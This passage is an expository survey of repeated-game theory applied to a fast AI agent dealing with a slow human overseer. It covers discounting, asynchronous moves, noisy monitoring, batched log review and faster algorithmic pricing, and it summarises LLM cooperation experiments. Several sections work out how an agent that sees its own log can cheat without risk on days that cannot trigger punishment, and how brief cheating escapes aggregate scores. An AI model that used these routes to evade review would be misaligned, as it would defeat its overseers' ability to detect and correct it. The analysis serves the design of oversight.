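Other bargains need only one patient party. Suppose a seller earns 6 from an honest sale, 10 from selling shoddy goods and nothing if the customer stays away. Each customer buys once, gains from good products, loses from shoddy ones and can see the seller's record. Customers have an immediate interest in buying as long as the record is clean, and the seller stays honest to keep it clean if its discount factor is at least 0.4. A slow but patient firm could deal with a short-sighted agent on similar terms if it made honesty immediately worthwhile for the agent, for instance by paying for each piece of work as soon as it has checked it.

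### When the other side's patience is unknown

The slow side often can't tell how an agent discounts the future. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) looks for strategies that don't depend on knowing the exact discount factor. A Blackwell equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold, including when the players' factors differ. In the running example with simultaneous moves, mutual trigger strategies qualify, with a threshold of 0.4. The slow side only needs to know that the agent's factor is at least 0.4 over the time the slow side takes to respond.

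With perfect monitoring, this extra requirement is not very restrictive. In the prisoner's dilemma, patient players can still sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax value. The requirement is more restrictive when players see only a noisy public signal. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example in which a good signal appears 90% of the time if both players cooperate, 80% if one defects and 10% if both do. A single defection is hard to detect because it only slightly lowers the chance of a good signal. If a player sometimes defects at random, their partner's defections become easier to detect, because a good signal is much less likely when both defect. This can raise both players' payoffs.

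A player will randomise only if cooperating and defecting are worth exactly the same to them. That equality depends on their exact discount factor, so a small error in the factor breaks it. In games with noisy public signals, a Blackwell equilibrium almost never includes such randomising unless the players can all observe a random event and act on it.

If each side has only its own noisy observations, and one side's errors reveal nothing about the other's, constant defection is the only Blackwell equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. A slow side unsure of an agent's patience therefore benefits greatly from a record that both sides can see and trust.

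### How language models respond to the chance of another round

Experimenters usually vary the value of the future by changing the chance that a game continues, and people respond strongly to this. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4, released in 2023, didn't adjust its play to different chances of continuing, or to the last round. They found this in further tests; most of their games lasted a known ten rounds.

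Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated a well-known human experiment with six models from 2024 and early 2025. With their payoffs, trigger strategies can support cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 0.54. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Chance of another round | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
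| 0 | 9 | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 38 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 38 | 38 | 99 | 1 |

The models' average cooperation rate hardly changed with the chance of another round, but that average includes two models that behaved in opposite ways regardless of the chance. The wording mattered more. The models cooperated 33% of the time when the game was described as having no chance of a second round and 16% when it was described as lasting exactly one round, although the two descriptions are equivalent.

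Some language models cooperate less when a game is likely to end sooner. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which models played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. As the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 10% to 25% and then 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85%, 77% and 2% of the time. This fits the theory, which says that with these payoffs cooperation can be sustained only if the chance of ending is no higher than 50%. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 88%, 87% and 96% of the time, so it cooperated most when the chance of ending was above that limit. The comparison is imperfect because strategies that scored well multiplied during each tournament, so the models faced different opponents. Each tournament was also run only once.

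Newer models seem better at telling whether a game has future rounds. In Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues' *CoopEval* (2026), all six models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, and repetition made cooperation possible. That cooperation fell drastically when their partners varied.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents decided whether to help others by donating something of their own, with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Most models cooperated more at higher factors, especially models trained to reason before answering.

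A model can respond to the prospect of future rounds without calculating what they are worth. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the prompt gave a chance of continuing than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. Smaller models showed no such difference. The larger model still didn't work backwards from a known last round, which suggests that it associated open-ended games with cooperation instead of working out its incentives. *SODE* (2026) reports that a reasoning model cooperated more, and more steadily, with a generous partner when the wording stressed the long term.

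These results don't reveal a stable discount rate. The experimenters supply the chance of another round, so a model that responds correctly may just be good at using a number in its prompt. Its choices are also little evidence of its own patience. Claude 3.5 cooperated even when there was no chance of another round, which patience can't explain because there was no later payoff to wait for. DeepSeek-R1 defected when the chance was 0.75, but mutual defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor, so the model need not have been impatient.

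Asking models directly about money and delay doesn't settle the matter either. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. By the questionnaire's usual formula, the answers from Claude and Gemini imply that a reward loses half its value when delayed by about 625 days, compared with 77 days for a human control group. But when the researchers had the small model Qwen3-4B answer as a heroin user, its figure fell from 400 days to about 244. An operator could change an agent's apparent patience just as easily, perhaps without its partner ever finding out.

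Many models don't choose consistently enough to have a discount rate. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several reasoning models, failed to show the expected pattern of being less willing to wait when the delay was longer and more willing when the reward was larger.

The rounds in these games have no set duration, so the games also don't show whether a model would count a delay in days or in its own steps. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 might treat a partner's response tomorrow as one round away and give it almost full weight. If it instead counted the 86,400 steps it could take in the meantime, it would give the response a weight of less than 0.0002.

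## What changes when one side moves far more often

Most of the theorems so far assume that each player moves once per period. If one party acts every second and its partner acts once a day, the partner's choice stays fixed while the other moves 86,400 times. Game theorists call this an asynchronously repeated game. Players earn payoffs in every period, but only some can change their action in a given period, and the rest repeat their previous one.

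Suppose the fast side can change its action at every tick and the slow side only at every Nth tick. When the slow side's turn comes, both sides choose at once, without seeing the other's choice. For the next N − 1 ticks, the fast side knows what the slow side is doing and that the slow side can't change it. *Tacit Coordination via Asynchronous Play* (Tsodikovich, 2019) analyses games with this timing.

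### The folk theorem still holds

Yoon (2001), in *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games*, proves that sufficiently patient players can still sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax value. The theorem has two main conditions. The first, bounded inaction, requires that every player get at least one chance to move within some fixed number of periods. The second requires that no two players rank all the outcomes, and lotteries over them, in the same way.

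A slow side that moves every N ticks satisfies bounded inaction, no matter how large N is. The prisoner's dilemma satisfies the other condition, because each player prefers defecting on a cooperator to being the cooperator who is defected on. Yoon also covers random timing with no fixed limit on the wait between moves, provided the average wait until everyone has had a move is finite and doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

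The "sufficiently patient" condition becomes harder to meet as N grows, because the slow side's response can come N ticks late. As the previous section showed with trigger strategies, this is a serious obstacle only if the fast side discounts future payoffs by the tick.

The fast side can also misbehave again before the slow side has responded to the first offence. Yoon's proof handles this by lengthening the punishment for each further offence committed during the wait. The basic punishment also grows with N. In the running example, if each player can expect more than 5 a tick once the punishment is over, the proof requires at least 15 ticks of punishment when N is 1 and about 11,200 when N is 1,000. Those 11,200 ticks include only about 11 of the slow side's turns, so the slow side doesn't have to punish for more turns than when N is 1.

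### Games in which the slow side needs to be unpredictable

The theorem guarantees outcomes above the minimax value, but a speed gap can change what a player can secure. Matching pennies is the clearest case. In one version, a guard chooses one of two doors to watch and a burglar chooses one to try. The guard wins 1 from the burglar if they choose the same door and loses 1 if they don't. If both choose afresh every night, each can secure an average of 0 by tossing a coin, whatever the other does.

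Now suppose the guard chooses a door on Monday and has to stay there all week. On the first night, the burglar can only guess. On the other six nights, the burglar sees where the guard is and tries the other door. The guard averages −6/7, or about −0.86. With N ticks between the slow side's moves, its average is

−(N − 1)/N,

and the fast side secures the mirror image, (N − 1)/N. When N is 1,000, the slow side loses 0.999 of the 1 at stake per tick. These are the values for very patient players. With a discount factor of δ per tick, Tsodikovich's general formula for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss gives the fast side (δ − δ^N)/(1 − δ^N).

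The apparent conflict with Yoon's theorem, which uses the ordinary minimax value (0 here), comes from different assumptions about a player who can't move. In Yoon's model, that player keeps the same odds and the coin is in effect tossed again at every tick, whereas in Tsodikovich's model the player keeps the result of the first toss. A guard who could leave behind a machine that picks a door at random each night would again secure 0, without making decisions any more often. *On asynchronously repeated games* (Takahashi and Wen, 2003) confirms that the classical folk theorem may not describe all the equilibrium payoffs when players move at different times.

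Keeping the timing secret helps much less. In *Agility in Repeated Games*, Spiegler (2014) studies a version in which a decision to switch is hidden from the opponent and takes effect after a random delay. The slower player loses nothing as long as the switch has at least a 50% chance of taking effect in each period, because it can then still switch half the time, as often as if it chose each move by tossing a coin.

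A party thousands of times slower is far below that threshold. Suppose the slow side can move with probability q at each tick, where q is less than a half, and the fast side doesn't know when. The slow side does best by switching doors whenever it can, but the fast side can still bet that the slow side hasn't moved and win 1 − 2q on average. With one chance per 1,000 ticks, secrecy reduces the slow side's average loss only from 0.999 to 0.998. This result is derived here for the guard's game and is not one of Spiegler's.

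### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides' minimax values stay at 0 for any N. The slow side can secure 0 by always defecting, and the fast side gains nothing from knowing this in advance because its best reply is also to defect. The slow side's constant defection also holds the fast side to 0. Tsodikovich's analysis implies that, in general, being stuck with one action doesn't lower what a player can secure if its safest choice is a single action it doesn't need to hide.

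The range of bargains that very patient players can sustain is therefore the same as with equal speeds. The slow side can protect itself by always defecting, but then it gives up the bargain. If it cooperates and the fast side defects, the slow side earns −4 per tick until its next turn. For example, a shop that must decide each morning whether to accept an agent's refund claims can avoid fraud by accepting none. If it accepts them, it is exposed to fraud for the rest of the day.

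### When hurting the slow side also hurts the fast side

Most relationships lie between matching pennies and a complete overlap of interests. For these cases, *Repeated Games with Asynchronous Moves* (Wen, 2002) introduces the effective minimax value, a lower limit on a player's equilibrium payoff that accounts for who can move when. Wen finds it by working backwards through the order of moves. Sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than this value.

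Tsodikovich uses a related definition that is easier to picture. It is the worst payoff a player can receive while every other player still gets at least what they could secure alone. The two definitions distinguish what an opponent could do to a player from what a sensible opponent would be willing to do.

An example Tsodikovich takes from Wen shows how much this matters. Two parties do better if they use the same standard, but the fast side prefers A and the slow side prefers B. Each cell gives the fast side's payoff first.

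| | Slow side uses A | Slow side uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast side uses A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fast side uses B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

With simultaneous moves, each side can hold the other to a payoff of 2/3. If the slow side moves only every N ticks, the fast side can see its choice and immediately choose the other standard. That would reduce the slow side's payoff to 2/(3N), or less than 0.001 when N is 1,000.

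But the fast side also earns 0 whenever the standards differ, and it can secure an average of 1 by going along with the slow side, so it won't accept less. Whenever the standards match, the slow side earns at least half as much as the fast side, so its average can't fall below 1/2 in equilibrium. The speed gap lowers the slow side's worst case from 2/3 to 1/2, however large N becomes. The guard has no such protection, because the burglar loses nothing by hurting the guard.

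Being stuck with an action can even improve the slow side's worst case. Tsodikovich adds a third option for the fast side, a kind of sabotage that gives the fast side 0 and the slow side −1. With simultaneous moves, the fast side can guarantee itself only 2/3, so it could spend two-thirds of its time on sabotage, earn 2 the rest of the time, and still average 2/3. The slow side would then average −1/3.

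If the slow side moves only every third tick or less often, a patient fast side can guarantee itself an average of 1. It can then spend at most half its time on sabotage, and the slow side's worst average rises to 0. By giving up flexibility, the slow side loses the ability to push the fast side's earnings below 1, so the fast side has more to lose from fighting.

Tsodikovich concludes that the slow side in such a game should announce that its action is fixed and for how long, as a seller does by publishing a catalogue price that a faster rival can follow. The effect depends on the payoffs, since the same timing made the slow side's worst case worse without the sabotage option.

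Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, gives two payoff thresholds for any repeating pattern of moves. Very patient players can sustain any payoff above the higher threshold in equilibrium, but none below the lower one. Yoon leaves open what happens between the two. Both thresholds depend only on the order in which the players make their last moves in the pattern, so they are the same whether the fast side moves twice or a thousand times for each of the slow side's moves.

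### Shared interests

If both sides want the same outcome, taking turns helps them reach it. Suppose each earns 2 when both use standard A, 1 when both use standard B, and 0 when they use different standards. With simultaneous moves, they can be stuck at B forever, because neither gains by switching alone.

Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, show that this can't happen if the players are patient and never move at the same moment. Their argument starts with the players at A. A player who leaves A gives up 2 right away, so she would leave only if staying led to a worse punishment later. But the other player has the same payoffs, so punishing her would hurt him equally, and he would do it only to avoid a still larger loss. Each threat would need a larger one behind it, which is impossible when payoffs are limited.

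The players stay at A once they reach it, so a patient player at B can switch to A, accept a payoff of 0 until the other player's turn, and count on the other to follow.

The theorem allows the players to move at very different rates, but a fast side that acts at every tick also acts at the slow side's ticks. A similar argument still gives nearly the same result. At its turn, the slow side can choose A, which may earn it 0 for one tick. The fast side then knows that A is fixed for the next N − 1 ticks and can earn 2 in each by using it too. Whatever the fast side earns, the slow side also earns, so in any equilibrium very patient players average at least

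2(N − 1)/N.

When N is 1,000, the bound is 1.998. Staying at B forever, which is worth 1, is no longer an equilibrium for patient players if N is three or more. This bound is derived from Lagunoff and Matsui's reasoning and is not a published result. The guard loses the same fraction, (N − 1)/N, because in both games it is the share of time in which the fast side knows what the slow side is committed to.

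The derivation also fits Lagunoff and Matsui's earlier working paper, *An "Anti-Folk Theorem" for a Class of Asynchronously Repeated Games* (1995). They find that as the timing changes from fully simultaneous to fully asynchronous, the set of equilibrium payoffs gradually shrinks towards the best one.

The result is also fragile because it requires the players' interests to coincide exactly. Ambrus and Ishii (2015), in *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination*, point out that the folk theorem applies to almost all other coordination games, so very patient players can again reach many different outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, where interests conflict, mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever the timing of moves.

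### Which side gets its way

When the parties want to coordinate but disagree about where, the timing can settle the dispute. Ambrus and Ishii (2011), in *Asynchronous Choice in Battle of the Sexes Games*, study players who can change their actions only at random moments. In one example, the first player prefers A and the second prefers B, with the first player's payoff listed first:

| | Second player at A | Second player at B |
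|---|---|---|
| First player at A | 4, 2 | 1, −4 |
| First player at B | −2, 3 | 2, 4 |

Each player gets to move once per unit of time on average, and both have a discount rate of 1 per unit. When the first player is at A, the second can earn 2 by joining. If the second holds out at B, it earns −4 until the first player's next move. Holding out would be worth only 0 even if the first player then switched to B for good, so the second player joins at A. Knowing this, the first player always chooses A, and both end up there from any starting point.

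The first player doesn't always gain from moving play to A, the outcome it prefers. If the players start at B, its expected payoff is 11/6, slightly less than the 2 from staying there, because the players spend time mismatched on the way.

This outcome is certain only at intermediate levels of patience. Very impatient players won't accept a temporary loss to switch standards, so they stay with the one they start with. Very patient players can both hold out, and either standard can win. Ambrus and Ishii's conditions guarantee A in this example if the discount rate is between roughly 0.52 and 2 per average wait. For parties that discount at 10% a year, the average wait between moves would have to be about 5 to 20 years. In most business relationships, where waits are shorter, such parties would count as very patient. For other payoffs, no level of patience produces a unique outcome.

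Both players in that model move equally often. Ambrus and Ishii remark, without proving it, that moving more often should make a player weaker, because the opponent is then committed to each choice for relatively longer.

In *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games*, Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) study games in which players revise their planned actions at random moments before a deadline, and only the plans in place at the deadline count. Stock exchanges have a similar arrangement before the market opens, when traders can post and withdraw orders that become binding at the opening. Calcagno and colleagues prove that if the payoffs are symmetric and the period before the deadline is long enough, the player who can revise less often almost certainly gets the outcome she prefers.

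The payoffs from Wen's example show why. Suppose the slow side can revise its plan once an hour on average and the fast side 1,000 times an hour, and each is holding out for its own standard. By Calcagno and colleagues' formulas, the fast side would rather give in once about 25 seconds remain, because it might still get another chance to revise but the slow side almost certainly won't. The slow side would give in only in the last 2.5 seconds, because until then it can expect the fast side to move first. The fast side can predict this, so it adopts B much earlier.

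The slow side still needs enough time before the deadline to put B in place, which takes several hours at one revision an hour. Without a deadline, a patient fast side has less reason to give in. If the slow side revises its choice every week, the fast side may accept a week of losses in the hope of getting its preferred standard for years.

### Which results cover a very large speed gap

The theorems make different assumptions about when players can move, and some of them exclude a party that is thousands of times faster.

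| Result | When players can move | Does it cover very unequal speeds? |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon's folk theorem | Everyone gets a move within a fixed number of periods | Yes, but the required patience per tick rises with N |
| Wen's folk theorem | Some players can't revise in every period | Yes, including one player who revises every N periods |
| Tsodikovich's formula for what each side can secure | One player moves every period, the other at dates known to both | Yes |
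| Spiegler's matching pennies | A switch has at least a 50% chance of taking effect each period | No |
| Lagunoff and Matsui's coordination result | No two players ever move at once | Yes, unless the fast side also moves at the slow side's ticks |
| Ambrus and Ishii's unique outcome | Both players move at random, equally often on average | No, apart from an informal remark |
| Calcagno and colleagues' deadline games | Players move at random, at different rates, before a deadline | Yes, if the slow side has time for several moves |

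## What the slow side can see, and how often it should look

The reaction-lag condition assumes that the slow side can tell for certain whether a breach has occurred once it looks. In practice, some customers complain about a refund agent that has done nothing wrong, and some frauds never draw a complaint. If the slow side punishes suspicious reports, it will sometimes punish honest behaviour, which reduces the gain from cooperating.

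### What false alarms cost

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce calculate this loss for two partners who see the same noisy report and can't tell from it which of them cheated. Suppose each day in the running example ends with a good or bad report. A bad report appears on 10% of days when both cooperate and on 50% of days when one cheats, so cheating makes a bad report l = 5 times as likely.

Cheating for a day gains 4 and raises the chance of a bad report by 40 percentage points. To deter it, a bad report must cost each partner 10 in expected future payoffs, for instance through some chance of a permanent return to mutual defection. But honest partners also get a bad report one day in ten, so they lose 1 a day on average. If both partners are always punished together, the best average payoff they can sustain is

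π − g/(l − 1) = 6 − 4/4 = 5.

The partners need a discount factor of at least 2/3 per day to reach this payoff, but more patience doesn't raise it. If l is 5/3 or lower, losses from false alarms cancel the gains from cooperation, and the partners can't cooperate at all.

### Why waiting can help

Now suppose the partners receive their reports only every fourth day, four at a time, and punish only if all four are bad. This happens to honest partners in one of every 10,000 four-day blocks. Cheating on one day makes it five times as likely, so the punishment deters cheating if its expected loss to honest partners is 1, as before. But they now bear that loss once every four days instead of every day, so the average daily loss falls to 0.25 and the average payoff rises to 5.75.

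Delaying the reports helps because a cheating partner can't adjust to them during the block. If the partners saw each report immediately, a single good one would rule out punishment for the rest of the block, and both would cheat until the next block began.

Four bad reports in a row are so rare that the punishment for them must be very large. The punishment can't take away more than the relationship is worth, so the interest rate has to be low enough to make the relationship worth that much. The table applies this limit to the example. Its last column assumes that the partners discount the future only because the relationship might end.

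| Days pooled | Best average payoff | Shortest expected relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 days |
| 2 | 5.5 | 20 days |
| 4 | 5.75 | 4.8 years |
| 7 | 5.86 | 4,700 years |

A less extreme rule makes weekly reports practical. If the partners punish when at least four of the seven reports are bad, they average about 5.73 and need only expect the relationship to last about four months. Game theorists call this kind of rule a review strategy.

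### When the fast side sees the record first

An AI agent often writes the log that a person later reviews, so it may know what the log contains days before the reviewer does. Under the weekly rule, an honest agent's first four daily reports are all good in about 66% of weeks. If the agent can see those reports, it knows the week can no longer produce four bad ones, and it can cheat for the remaining three days without risk.

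The slow side could write a rule that leaves no safe days, but it would then lose the whole benefit of waiting. If the agent knows each report before it next acts, every day's report must deter cheating on its own. A bad report must therefore worsen the agent's prospects by at least 10 compared with a good one, and an honest agent again loses at least 1 a day. The best payoff falls back to 5, however long the slow side waits before it reads the log. This argument is derived from Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's reasoning but is not one of their results. It implies that the benefit comes from keeping the fast side uninformed, not from reading the log late.

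Research on employment contracts suggests the same conclusion. In *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) describe a model by Holmström and Milgrom in which an agent works for many periods and is paid at the end. Without feedback, the employer's profit approaches the ideal as the number of periods grows, but with feedback the shortfall does not approach zero.

*Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2007) studies an employer who alone sees the worker's output. If the last period is known, the best contract destroys value only after the worst possible sequence of results, just as the partners above punish only after four bad reports. If there is no end date, the employer loses nothing by paying a constant wage and giving no feedback until it fires the worker.

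Many agents will fall between these cases, because they can guess their assessments without seeing them. Chan and Zheng (2009) find that the loss from punishment grows as the two sides' evaluations become more correlated. As the correlation disappears, the loss approaches the one in Fuchs's model. They also find that the employer should punish poor work late in the contract even if earlier evaluations were good, which makes it harder for a worker to coast on a good start. A worker who starts badly should also be able to make up for it.

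A slow side that receives reports late can also respond to each one separately instead of pooling them. In their theorem on delayed information, Fudenberg and colleagues do this by dividing the relationship into threads. If reports arrive at most six days late, there are seven threads, one for each day of the week. The players' actions on a Monday depend only on reports about earlier Mondays, which everyone has seen by then, so a player gains nothing from seeing Monday's report early.

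Threads require more patience, because each response comes a week later. With clear reports, the running example's threshold of 0.4 applies to a whole week, or about 0.88 per day. Threads also work with noisy reports, but they don't reduce the losses from false alarms, so the payoff in the example stays at 5. Hiding the reports and pooling them would raise it to 5.73, but this fails if the agent finds a way to see them.

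The method requires each report to show which period it is about. If there is no limit on how late reports can be, Fudenberg and colleagues also require that few reports go missing altogether, and that either the reports are almost perfectly accurate or the players can send each other messages faster than the reports arrive. Their theorem also assumes that everyone acts once per period.

### When the record shows who cheated

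In Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's model, the partners have to punish each other because they can't tell from the report who cheated. An agent's log usually shows who cheated, so the slow side can shift future payoffs from the agent's operator to itself instead of ending the relationship. In *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that withholding feedback helps patient parties much less when payoffs can be shifted this way. Pooling reports makes them more informative, but it also requires larger rewards and punishments, which leave less room to shift payoffs without lowering their total, and this nearly cancels the gain.

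In games with a limited number of actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the loss with public reports shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ) as the players become more patient. Hiding the reports can reduce the loss further by a factor of at most about √(−log(1 − δ)), ignoring a constant multiplier. At δ = 0.9999, that factor is about 3.

If the parties can pay each other, a false alarm need not destroy any value, because one side receives whatever the other pays. Secrecy is therefore most useful when the slow side can punish the agent only by refusing to deal with it any further.

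### Good news, bad news and actions that change quickly

So far, each report has covered a full day of unchanged behaviour. But a fast agent can cheat for ten minutes and then stop. Whether this matters depends on what the reports record. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce examine signals that arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). In their model, the partners hold their actions fixed for a period of length t and then see what signals arrived.

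In the first case, the signals are bad news, such as complaints, which cheating makes more frequent. If complaints arrive once a day under cooperation and five times a day under cheating, a complaint in any short period is about five times as likely under cheating. As the period gets shorter, this evidence doesn't weaken, and the best payoff approaches 5.

In the second case, the signals are good news, such as completed orders, and cheating makes them rarer. Suppose they arrive twice a day under cooperation and once a day under cheating. The partners can then punish only when nothing arrives, which cheating makes e^t times likelier over t days. In a single hour, nothing arrives 92% of the time under cooperation and 96% under cheating, so an empty hour is hardly any evidence. Cooperation requires e^t to exceed 5/3, which means that

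t > ln(5/3) ≈ 0.51 days.

If the partners can change their actions more often than about twice a day, cooperation collapses, even though the orders still arrive at the same rates.

An AI agent never has to keep its behaviour fixed for half a day. If it also sees the orders as they arrive, good news can't support any cooperation in this example. Hiding the orders from the agent restores some cooperation. Suppose the slow side checks every T days and punishes only if no order arrived in that time. The same reasoning as before gives an average payoff of about 6 − 4/T for a patient agent that can cheat for as short a time as it likes. With a check every three days, the payoff is about 4.67, provided the parties expect the relationship to last about a year. This result is again a derivation.

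Many records are measures that fluctuate all the time, such as total revenue, rather than separate events like complaints or orders. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, show that such measures are much weaker evidence when players act often. If the period becomes a hundred times shorter, the gain from cheating for one period falls a hundredfold, but the chance of a false alarm per period falls only about tenfold, so false alarms per day rise about tenfold. With complaints, false alarms per period fall as fast as the gain does. Players who act very often can therefore use a fluctuating measure only to shift payoffs between themselves, while sudden events such as complaints can also justify punishments that hurt both.

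Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate this with two business partners who earn 2 each if both work. If only one works, the shirker earns 4 and the worker loses 1. If they see only the total revenue from many small accounts and can change their effort often enough, they can't sustain joint effort however patient they are, and their combined payoff can't exceed 3. Suppose they instead see occasional costly mistakes, which happen at a rate of 0.25 when both work and 3.25 when one shirks. If each mistake lowers each partner's future payoffs by 2/3, patient partners can get close to 1.83 each. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's formula gives the same figure, with g = 2 and l = 13.

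When the other side consists of customers who each deal with the agent once, the parties can't settle matters by shifting future payoffs, because the customers have no future payoffs to shift. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, study one lasting player who faces a series of such opponents. They find these limits as the periods become very short:

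| What the customers can see | Best outcome for the lasting player |
|---|---|
| Sudden events that cheating makes more frequent | Some cooperation |
| Sudden events that cheating makes rarer | No cooperation |
| A fluctuating measure whose average changes with cheating | No cooperation |
| A fluctuating measure that cheating makes more variable | Nearly full cooperation, if the player is patient |
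| A fluctuating measure that cheating makes less variable | Some cooperation |

Even a small effect on variability can therefore change the conclusion, and so can the level of detail. *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals* points out that sales and prices change one transaction at a time, and look continuous only because observers see many transactions added together. It finds that different ways of speeding up a game can lead to very different equilibria, even if the signals look the same in the limit.

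### How much information cooperation needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit that applies to any noisy monitoring, whoever sees the reports. In every equilibrium, each possible deviation satisfies

deviation gain ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probabilities of the possible reports. The relative change for each report is its probability under cheating minus its probability under cooperation, divided by its probability under cooperation. Detectability is the average of the squares of these changes, weighted by each report's probability under cooperation. In the daily example it is 0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × 0.44², or about 1.78.

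Payoff variance is how much the player's payoff varies over the course of the equilibrium. It has to be above zero because a report can deter cheating only if it affects the player's payoff. With a deviation gain of 4 and δ = 0.99, the variance must be at least 0.09. If the players either both cooperate or both defect, they must defect at least about 0.25% of the time.

This would still leave an average payoff of 5.98, well above the 5 that Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's partners can reach. The bound is more generous because it allows for the best possible use of the reports, including by a neutral mediator who sees them all, hides them from the players and privately recommends an action to each player each period. Passing this test doesn't guarantee cooperation. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's prisoner's dilemma with very short periods, the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ must be at least 2 to reach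 90% of the payoff from full cooperation, and a ratio of about 339 is certain to be enough.

The bound also implies that dividing time more finely changes little by itself. If the information per hour stays the same, cutting each period into N steps reduces both the information per step and 1 − δ to about 1/N of their original values, so their ratio hardly changes. Suppose a log provides detectability of 0.5 a day to parties that discount at 10% a year. With daily periods, δ/(1 − δ) is about 3,650, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 1,825. With one-second periods, δ/(1 − δ) is about 315 million and detectability is about 0.0000058, which again gives about 1,825.

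The result is different for an agent that applies a fixed discount factor to each of its own steps. If it runs 100 times faster and the log provides no more information per hour, detectability per step falls to a hundredth while δ stays the same. The largest gain the reports can deter then falls to a tenth.

Speed can also increase the gain from cheating. If it multiplies that gain by k, the bound requires k² times the detectability, other things being equal. With complaints, detectability over a short time is proportional to the square of the number of extra complaints that cheating causes. If every theft is equally likely to cause a complaint, k times the thefts produce exactly the required k² increase in detectability. The bound tightens only if the extra thefts are less likely to cause complaints than the first ones. Both applications to a speed gap are derived from Sugaya and Wolitzky's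 bound.

### Reviewing an agent's log in batches

A person who reviews an agent's work once a week can do better than one who reacts to every bad day, but only if the agent doesn't know how the week is going. The agent usually knows what is in its own log, but the reviewer can still hide the assessment, for example by having customers send complaints directly to the reviewer, or by choosing which entries to check after the week is over. Most of the advantage of weekly review disappears if the agent can predict what a check will find.

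The reviewer also needs a list of individual complaints or errors, which can still reveal an agent that cheats for a few minutes at a time. A weekly score that combines thousands of actions can hide such an episode in its normal fluctuations, and a shortage of good results is weak evidence about any short period.

When reports are noisy, a weekly review deters cheating only if the gain from it is much smaller. With clear reports and a discount rate of 10% a year, it deters a fast side that would gain up to about 780 times the basic amount by cheating. With the noisy daily reports described above, pooled and hidden from the agent, punishing after four bad reports deters cheating only if the gain is at most about 13 times the basic amount. Punishing after three raises the limit to about 15 times, and no other cut-off does better. These figures assume that heavy cheating is no more likely than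 light cheating to cause a bad report.

Reacting to each day's report would lower the limit further, to about 6 times the basic amount, because the reviewer would punish an honest agent more often. More accurate reports would help far more than faster reactions. If honest days produced a bad report 1% of the time instead of 10%, a reviewer who reacted daily could deter an agent that gains up to about 71 times the basic amount, even if the agent saw every report.

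## How a faster seller can force up a slower rival's price

A party that can punish a breach almost at once can also use that threat to demand more than an even bargain. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) show how this works between two competing sellers. One seller has a program that reacts quickly to its rival's price, and uses it to push that price above the level ordinary competition would produce. Brown and MacKay call this coercion because the rival doesn't have to agree to anything or care about the future.

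### Speed and commitment

In the model, the slow firm can change its price only at the start of each period. The fast firm sets a price at the same moment, then sees the slow firm's price and can change its own before the period ends. The speed parameter α is the share of the period that remains once the fast firm has reacted. If the slow firm reprices every hour and the fast firm every 15 minutes, α is 3/4. At α = 0 the two firms price simultaneously, and at α = 1 the fast firm reacts instantly.

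In the model, γ measures the fast firm's commitment to its pricing rule: it is the probability that the firm can't rewrite the rule in a given period. The results depend only on the product βγ, where β is the firm's discount factor. If the slow firm reprices daily and the fast firm reprograms its software about once a month, γ is about 0.97. A program that changes prices every minute can therefore provide strong commitment, as long as the firm rarely rewrites its rule.

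The rule contains two target prices, p_a for the fast firm and p_b for the slow one. The fast firm starts each period at p_a and stays there if the slow firm charges p_b. If the slow firm charges anything else, the fast firm switches to whatever price is now most profitable for itself. The slow firm knows the rule and cares only about its profit in the current period. It therefore charges p_b if no other price p̂ would earn it more:

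π_b(p_b, p_a) ≥ (1 − α) × π_b(p̂, p_a) + α × π_b(p̂, R_a(p̂)).

Here π_b is the slow firm's profit as a function of its own price and the fast firm's price, in that order, and R_a(p̂) is the fast firm's most profitable reply to p̂. A slow firm that undercuts p_b gains for a share 1 − α of the period and loses during the rest. The fast firm picks the pair of targets that maximizes its own profit subject to this condition.

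Punishing the slow firm costs the fast firm nothing, since the punishment is also its most profitable reply. But the fast firm finds it hard to keep its own price high while the slow firm complies, which is why it needs a way to commit.

### Four corner cases

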